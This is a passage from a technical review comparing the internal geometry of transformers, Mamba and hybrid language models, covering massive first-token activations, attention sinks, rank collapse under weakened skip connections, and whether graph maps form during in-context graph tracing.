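The leading explanation for the dominant direction is that transformers give the first token of a text extreme values in a few coordinates, the massive activations described earlier. First tokens are rare in a corpus, but they can still determine its PC1. The sample of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz came from 1,500 texts, so about one vector in 333 belongs to a first token. If all first-token vectors point the same way, and each is $r$ times as long as an ordinary vector, the share of variance along their direction is roughly

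$$\frac{0.003\,r^2}{1+0.003\,r^2}.$$

This is 23% for $r=10$ and 97% for $r=100$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed ratios of 100 or more in the middle layers of transformers, so first tokens alone could make a whole corpus look one-dimensional. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report no comparison that excludes first tokens. First tokens may not explain the whole difference, because Mamba's vectors also looked more spread out than Pythia's in a plot of the sentences about facts, where the chosen tokens usually come later in the text.

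Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link these long vectors to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention although they contribute little content. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token prevented both the sinks and the apparent compression. The share of attention heads in the affected layers that used the first token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M, the extreme values build up in several stages. Blocking one stage reduced the compression, and blocking all of them eliminated it. Capping the extreme values in Pythia-410M also reduced the compression and generally weakened the sinks.

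The first token's length appears more closely linked to compression than to sinks. From one layer to the next, changes in that length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy measure of spread, but only 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks. In some models, the sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that transformers mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle ones and refine it for prediction in the late ones. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers work best on vectors from 25% to 75% of the way through the model, where compression is strongest. But the first token accounts for nearly all of the largest singular value in those layers, so the measured compression does not show that the other tokens' vectors, which hold most of the text's content, become simpler.

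Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward networks, write the extreme values into the residual stream. Later layers carry them along, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks counting attention and feed-forward networks separately, block 14 writes them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. This cancellation would help explain why the gap in RankMe between transformers and state-space models does not extend to the final layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the extreme values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, as the calculation above assumes.

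Sun and colleagues also showed that massive activations and sinks can be separated. Changing how a model normalises its vectors suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place, and removing either did not make the model worse at predicting text. Attention can therefore work without extreme values in the residual stream. If those values cause the dominant direction, a model with attention need not have one.

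### First tokens in hybrids and in Mamba

In hybrid models, which combine full attention with layers that carry a fixed-size state, the position of the attention layers determines where the extreme values appear. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that these values peaked immediately before each full-attention layer. The values faded between attention layers that were far apart but persisted between those that were close together. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models, including Nemotron-H and Zamba2, which combine attention with Mamba-2.

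To test whether attention placement causes the pattern, Su and colleagues trained 24-layer hybrids from scratch with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position, and found that the peak moved with the attention layer. In a larger model, they followed one coordinate across layers. Layer 11 wrote an extreme value at one token, and attention in layer 12 used that token as an attention sink. Layer 12 then cancelled most of the value with an update of the opposite sign.

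This timing does not fit Jamba2 well. If these peaks caused Jamba2's dominant direction, the PC1 share should be highest just before each attention layer and fall after it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz instead report that it rises at the attention layer and declines over the following Mamba layers. The mismatch could disappear if one study labels layers by input and the other by output. Su and colleagues did not test Jamba2. Measuring its PC1 share with and without first tokens would show whether the extreme values cause the dominant direction.

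The extreme values also affect behaviour. When Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before every full-attention layer in six hybrids, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. In the two hybrids where they also tried zeroing four random coordinates instead, accuracy stayed near normal. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings, because a model that has learned to rely on these values can fail without them even if another model works without them.

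State-space models can also show first-token effects. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a Mamba layer's output at position $l$ as a weighted sum of the current and earlier tokens, $\sum_{j\le l}A_{lj}x_j$, which can be compared with attention. The paper treats depth as continuous time and normalises every vector to length one. Under further assumptions, including model weights that do not change with depth, it proves that from nearly all starting points, every token converges to the first token's vector or its opposite. In FalconMamba-7B, the weight on the first token grew with depth and dominated in the later layers.

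Taken literally, the theorem predicts that all tokens end up on a line, but Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that FalconMamba's vectors are well spread. The theorem describes a simplified model of unlimited depth, so it may indicate a tendency that holds only partly in real models. The late rise in cosine similarity in Mamba-2.8B is consistent with this. The FalconMamba results also show that a model can give the first token a large weight without a dominant direction in its residual stream.

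### From a corpus to a single prompt

The first token probably causes much of the difference in PC1 share between transformers and Mamba, but the graph maps are computed from word means that exclude it. A transformer's high PC1 share on a corpus is therefore no reason to expect its maps to be clearer than Mamba's.

Representations can span many dimensions across a corpus even if they lie in a plane within each text, and the planes can also raise the corpus's dimension. Ransome found that the plane of a graph map depends on which words occupy which positions. If each of 1,500 texts arranged its words in a different plane, the planes would supply up to 3,000 directions, enough for the pooled vectors to vary along all 2,048 dimensions of Pythia-1.4B's residual stream.

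The corpus results do give some reason to look for graph maps in Mamba. Tokens have similar neighbours in Pythia and Mamba, so the word vectors that a map would build on are probably similar too. Mamba also has the components that neighbour mixing needs. A short convolution in each layer blends each token with the few before it, and the layer adds its output to a residual stream that preserves the token's own vector. Mamba's success on the hidden-state task shows that it can track structure specific to one sequence. Giving the same random walks to Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, which share a tokenizer, would test the prediction directly.

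## What happens to the geometry when one part of the architecture is changed?

Pythia and Mamba differ in several ways, and so do the two kinds of layer in Jamba2, so neither comparison can show which component causes a difference in geometry. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one component and keep the rest the same.

Researchers can change one part of the architecture before or after training. If they change a trained model, all other weights stay the same, but the later layers then receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. If they make the change before training, the layers can adapt to it, but every weight in the model may end up different.

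### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

The best-known result of this kind concerns a transformer reduced to its attention layers, without feed-forward networks or skip connections. Skip connections add each layer's input to its output and so form the residual stream. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that, if the weights of this reduced network are small enough, the token vectors of a text converge to a single vector at a doubly exponential rate as the network gets deeper.

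Two tokens on a line are enough to show why. Put them at $r$ and $-r$, and let each position serve as query, key and value. The first token's score is $r^2$ with itself and $-r^2$ with the other token. After the softmax, its new position is

$$r'=r\tanh(r^2)\approx r^3\quad\text{for small } r.$$

The value of $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.12 after one layer, 0.0018 after two and about 0.000000006 after three. If the attention weights stayed fixed after the first layer, $r$ would shrink by only a factor of four per layer, to 0.12, 0.03 and 0.007. The collapse speeds up because tokens that are close together get similar scores. Attention then becomes more uniform, and uniform attention gives every token the same average.

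The general bound has the same cubic form. Let $\mathrm{res}(X)$ be what is left of the token vectors $X$ after subtracting the single vector that fits them best. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, keys of dimension $d_k$ and weights whose size is limited by $\beta$,

$$\lVert\mathrm{res}(X^L)\rVert\le\left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\lVert\mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L}.$$

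Adding a skip connection makes the tokens in this example move apart. The new position becomes $r+r\tanh(r^2)$, so $r$ grows from 0.5 to 0.62 and then 0.85. A feed-forward network helps less. If it can stretch differences by at most a factor of $\lambda$, then the new position $r'$ is at most about $\lambda r^3$, which is still smaller than $r$ whenever $r<1/\sqrt\lambda$. The network can therefore keep distant tokens apart, but tokens that are already close still move closer together.

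Dong and colleagues tested BERT, Albert and XLNet on 32 passages of 128 tokens. When they removed the skip connections, the token representations rapidly became alike in all three models, and the feed-forward networks did not seem to help prevent this. They warn that the feed-forward networks were receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on, and expect that retraining would slow the collapse.

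"Collapse" here means that the differences between token vectors become small compared with the vectors themselves. PCA would not detect this, because it subtracts the mean and ignores overall size. In the two-token example, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 80 million while PC1 holds 100% of the variance throughout.

### What later work revised

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models like GPT, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Pure attention still makes the tokens converge, provided that some token can influence all the others, directly or through several layers. The guaranteed rate is exponential rather than doubly exponential, and it is slower when attention is local. With 128 tokens and a window of eight, the first token needs 19 layers to influence the last one.

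Wu and colleagues also proved that the effect of layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, depends on the value matrices. With orthogonal value matrices, the tokens still converge under certain starting conditions, but other value matrices allow stable arrangements of any rank. This corrects Dong and colleagues' earlier conclusion that layer normalisation plays no role.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that skip connections almost always prevent rank collapse, even without feed-forward networks, and that feed-forward networks are needed instead to create directions outside the span of the original token vectors. The argument concerns exact rank, which counts every direction with any variance. A set of representations with 99.9% of its variance along PC1 can still have full rank, so the result does not rule out severe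 concentration.

A transformer with all its usual components can still have tokens that are similar, though not identical. GPT-2 Medium, for example, has layers with high average similarity between tokens, according to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025).

### How weak must a skip connection be?

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, changed only the strength of the skip connection while small language models were training. The models had 12 or 24 layers and about 9 to 11 million parameters. Each layer computed

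$$x\leftarrow\alpha x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),\qquad x\leftarrow\alpha x+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN is layer normalisation and MLP the feed-forward network. An ordinary transformer has $\alpha=1$. The researchers kept that value for 1,500 training steps, then lowered it gradually to 0.02 over the next 1,500.

The measure of collapse was the stable rank of the centred token vectors in the last layer, which is their total variance divided by the variance along PC1. This is the inverse of the PC1 share, so the collapse threshold, a stable rank of 1.5, corresponds to a share of 67%. The networks crossed this threshold only when $\alpha$ had fallen to between 0.02 and 0.03. By then attention was almost uniform, and the networks predicted text about as badly as a model based only on how often each token occurs.

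Every network was still healthy when $\alpha$ had been lowered to 0.1, so an ordinary skip connection is at least ten times as strong as these networks needed. Complete rank collapse is therefore unlikely to explain the dominant direction in ordinary transformers, although much larger models might have a different threshold.

The networks followed a different path back when Hofmann and Mäder raised $\alpha$ again at the same rate. The 12-layer networks in the main study recovered at values between 0.25 and 0.97, and the 24-layer ones only at 1. Switching directly to 0.1 restored two of eight networks in the main study and five of ten in a replication. The same architecture can therefore be healthy or collapsed at $\alpha = 0.1$, depending on its training history.

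The two-token example suggests why a collapsed network gets stuck. When both tokens are at nearly the same place, shifting attention from one to the other barely changes the output, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve the attention weights. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the gradient on the query and key weights was below $10^{-6}$ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in networks that had not collapsed. Adding a penalty for low rank to the training objective did not help, because its gradient did not reach the layers that needed to change.

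A temporary increase in the learning rate can also lower the stable rank. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight healthy 24-layer networks, without changing the skip connection. The stable rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but it later recovered in all eight without intervention. In both experiments, the loss stayed above that of the control networks even after the rank recovered.

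### Concentrated attention and collapsed vectors

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) claims more broadly that any layer that mixes tokens by comparing their content will concentrate its weights on a few tokens and compress the tokens' representations into a few directions. It calls this mixing "routing" and measures it by the largest share of the total weight that any one token receives.

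How concentrated the routing is does not determine whether representations collapse. If each of 128 tokens attends evenly to all 128, every token receives 1/128 of the total attention weight and all the outputs are identical. If each token attends only to itself, every token still receives 1/128 of the total, but the outputs are as different as the inputs. The collapsed networks of Hofmann and Mäder had almost uniform attention, so removing concentration from a model does not necessarily prevent collapse and could even accompany it.

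The theoretical paper *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also distinguishes rank collapse from entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on too few tokens. It relates both to the strength of the residual connections and the size of the initial weights.

In transformers, Balasubramanian measured both properties. The study covers nine models, four from the GPT-2 family and five from the Pythia family, on 150 passages of 128 tokens. For each attention head, it reports how much of the variance among a passage's key vectors lies along the first eight components:

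| Model | Keys | Shuffled baseline | Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-2 XL | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Pythia-160M | 89% | 82% | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 57% | 37% | 16% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75% | 54% | 26% |

The keys exceeded both baselines in all nine models. The Gaussian baseline depends only on the number of coordinates per head, which ranges from 64 in the smaller models to 256 in Pythia-1B.

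The shuffled baseline is harder to interpret. Balasubramanian describes it as a permutation of token positions within each passage, but reordering a set of vectors cannot change its principal components, a point the paper makes about graphs. Since the share fell, the procedure must have changed the vectors. It may have scrambled the text before the model processed it, in which case the gap between keys and baseline would measure the effect of word order. Or it may have permuted each coordinate separately, in which case the gap would measure the correlations between coordinates.

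### What the gate and decay ablations measured

Mamba has no attention weights, but the input at position $s$ has an equivalent weight in the output at position $t$:

$$\alpha_{t,s}=C_t\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}e^{\Delta_rA}\Big)\Delta_sB_s .$$

The gate $\Delta$ depends on the current token and controls how strongly that token writes to the state. Balasubramanian replaced $\Delta$ with its mean in four Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest share, which had peaked at 0.23 to 0.31, fell by 0.17 to 0.28, leaving little concentration.

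This is evidence that the gate, rather than $B$ or $C$, causes most of the unevenness. Freezing the gate must have some effect, because the formula makes a token's weight proportional to its own $\Delta_s$. Balasubramanian also seems to have recalculated the weights without running the changed model. Intact Mamba models had low-rank structure, with eight components explaining 93% to 95% of the variance in $B$, compared with 65% for noise. The study doesn't report this measurement after freezing the gate, so the ablation is evidence only about routing, not about the low-rank structure.

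The other recurrent model was RWKV-4, with 169 million parameters. In each of its channels, a token's influence fades at a fixed, learned rate. When Balasubramanian made this influence fade almost immediately, the largest share, which had peaked at 0.28, fell to 0.015 at every layer. With no fading, the peak hardly changed, but the share passed 0.20 at 17% of the model's depth instead of 50%.

Here Balasubramanian reran the full model, so the change could spread from layer to layer. But the drop to 0.015 is again what one would expect from the arithmetic, because if every position reads only from its immediate past, every token is read about equally often and none can stand out. Balasubramanian did not report whether the token vectors became more or less spread out, although rerunning the model made it possible to measure this.

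Only the experiment on graph neural networks compares how far representations collapse. These networks repeatedly update each node's vector from those of its neighbours. Balasubramanian trained one kind that learns how much attention to give each neighbour and another that averages them with fixed weights. On three small graphs of university web pages, the first four components held this share of the variance in the node vectors:

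| Graph | Learned attention | Fixed averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 97% | 69% |
| Texas | 96% | 77% |
| Wisconsin | 94% | 85% |

Fixed averaging already makes neighbouring nodes alike, and learned attention is associated with further concentration. However, the task sorts the pages into five classes, and five class averages span at most four dimensions, so a network that separated the classes perfectly, with no other variation, would have a share of 100%. The network with attention was also more accurate on Cornell and Wisconsin, so its higher share may partly reflect better classification rather than a loss of useful information.

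These results show that particular components control how unevenly Mamba and RWKV weight earlier tokens, but they do not establish that content-based routing causes representations to collapse in either model.

### Transformers that reuse their layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) keeps attention but changes how a transformer gets its depth. Its largest comparison uses three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One is a standard 36-layer transformer. The second, a grown model, goes from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle four. The third, a looped model, runs one block of eight layers twice, so it does 36 layers of computation with 28 distinct layers.

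In an appendix, Kapl and colleagues test these models and smaller ones on graph tracing, with nine or sixteen common nouns placed on a square grid in 200 random arrangements. They plot accuracy against context length, scoring it as Park and colleagues did, but do not conclude which design does better. They did not measure the geometry of the word vectors.

The appendix improves on the earlier memorisation curves by counting how often the current word in the actual walk has already been followed by another word, rather than treating the words as independent draws. Its curves show when copying becomes possible.

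Other experiments in the paper suggest that reused layers make copying more important. Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads with averages. When they did this to a large enough share of heads, few-shot performance and the benefit of longer context fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Kapl and colleagues trained each design only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

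Duplicating or looping a block that contains a previous-token head may repeat the head's neighbour mixing. On the ten-node ring, a second round of mixing raised the map's share of the variance from 60% to 77%. A grown or looped model could therefore have a clearer map without necessarily making better predictions, which is a reason to measure the maps as well. However, duplicated heads continue to train separately and may stop doing the same thing.

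### Should Mamba have a graph map?

Mamba's short convolutions mix adjacent words without attention. Each convolution replaces every coordinate with a weighted sum of that coordinate's values at the current position and, typically, the three before it. In a random walk on the graph, the word two positions back is either the current word itself or two links away from it.

The ring calculation extends easily to this case. Suppose that a layer gives weight $a_s$ to the word $s$ steps back. Averaged over many occurrences of the current word, going back one more step multiplies each wave by another factor of $\cos\theta$. The wave's total multiplier is therefore

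$$\sum_{s\ge0}a_s\cos^s\theta .$$

If the layer's memory fades by a constant factor $a$ at each step, the sum is $1/(1-a\cos\theta)$, which is largest for the smoothest wave. The two smoothest waves form the ring, and the table gives the share of variance they would account for with ten nodes and random starting vectors.

| What is combined with the word's own vector | Share held by the ring |
|---|---|
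| Nothing | 22% |
| The previous word, at equal strength | 60% |
| The previous three words, at equal strength | 77% |
| All earlier words, halving in strength at each step | 49% |
| All earlier words, fading by 10% at each step | 82% |
| The previous word, subtracted | under 1% |

Either a short convolution or a fading memory can therefore produce the map without previous-token heads. The main risk is that convolution weights can be negative, as in the last row. As with attention heads, the map should appear only if the neighbour's content reaches the residual stream with its original direction largely intact.

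There is good evidence that convolutions can do at least part of the job of previous-token heads. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies induction circuits in hybrids that alternate recurrent or sliding-window layers with full attention, and finds that the layers before full attention mark each position with information about the previous token.

Cheng and colleagues tested this in trained hybrids with 79 and 318 million parameters by removing the earlier tokens from particular convolutions. This eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right answer when done in the path that forms queries, but had little effect in the path that forms values. In a separate test, they disrupted the early layers and restored only the keys that full attention receives at the position of the word to be copied. This recovered about 99% of the lost preference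 in the smaller recurrent hybrid and 83% in the larger one.

If Arditi is right that the map is a by-product of this marking, these hybrids should have graph maps too. However, when Cheng and colleagues strengthened the recurrent state in a small hybrid, the model marked positions only weakly but still recalled well, because it read the answer from its state instead. A recurrent model could therefore trace a graph accurately with only a faint map.

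None of the graph-tracing studies described so far tested Mamba, RWKV or a hybrid, so the prediction remains open. The decay ablation is an unusually direct way to test it. When RWKV's state decays almost at once, each position still combines the current word with the previous one, which is all that neighbour mixing requires, but the model can no longer retrieve what followed the same word hundreds of words earlier. If mixing causes the map, the map should remain even though copying from distant text fails. The same test would work in a transformer whose attention window covers only two tokens.

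Testing Mamba could also help explain why Llama's map takes hundreds of tokens to appear. Mamba's convolution weights are the same at the start of a prompt as after 1,400 tokens, so the convolution alone should produce a map early. If Mamba's map also took hundreds of tokens to appear, the delay in Llama could not be due only to how attention heads form links over a long prompt.

### Mamba and graphs that do not come from walks

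Two studies of Mamba have found graph structure in other settings. One of them, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to remember the links of one fixed graph in their weights. It reports similar geometry in transformers, Mamba and simpler neural networks, so this geometry does not depend on attention. A basic two-layer model that could store the links only in its node vectors produced an even clearer map of the graph than the transformer did.

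These maps formed over many training steps, whereas in graph tracing the model has to form the map from the prompt. Mamba's success in the first setting shows that its vectors can hold such a map, but not that Mamba would form one while reading a walk.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because every prompt contains a new graph. Each graph is a star with several arms of equal length. The prompt lists its links as pairs of nodes, then names the centre and the end of one arm, and the model has to give the path between them. The researchers trained a small Mamba and a small transformer on this task from scratch.

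Trainin and colleagues averaged each node's vectors over its occurrences in the list and measured how well clusters of these averages matched distance from the centre. The match was better in Mamba than in the transformer at many layers. They suggest that Mamba represents the graph more effectively, although the two models also differed in depth (22 blocks against 12).

Distance from the centre gives much less information than a map, because it does not distinguish one arm from another. Some distances are also easy to get from the list of links. The centre is the first node in one link for every arm, while the end of an arm appears only once, as the second node in its link. The nodes between them all have the same role in the list, so the model must connect several links to tell their distances apart. Trainin and colleagues trained their models specifically to do this, whereas Llama produced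 its grid from a random walk without any training on the task.
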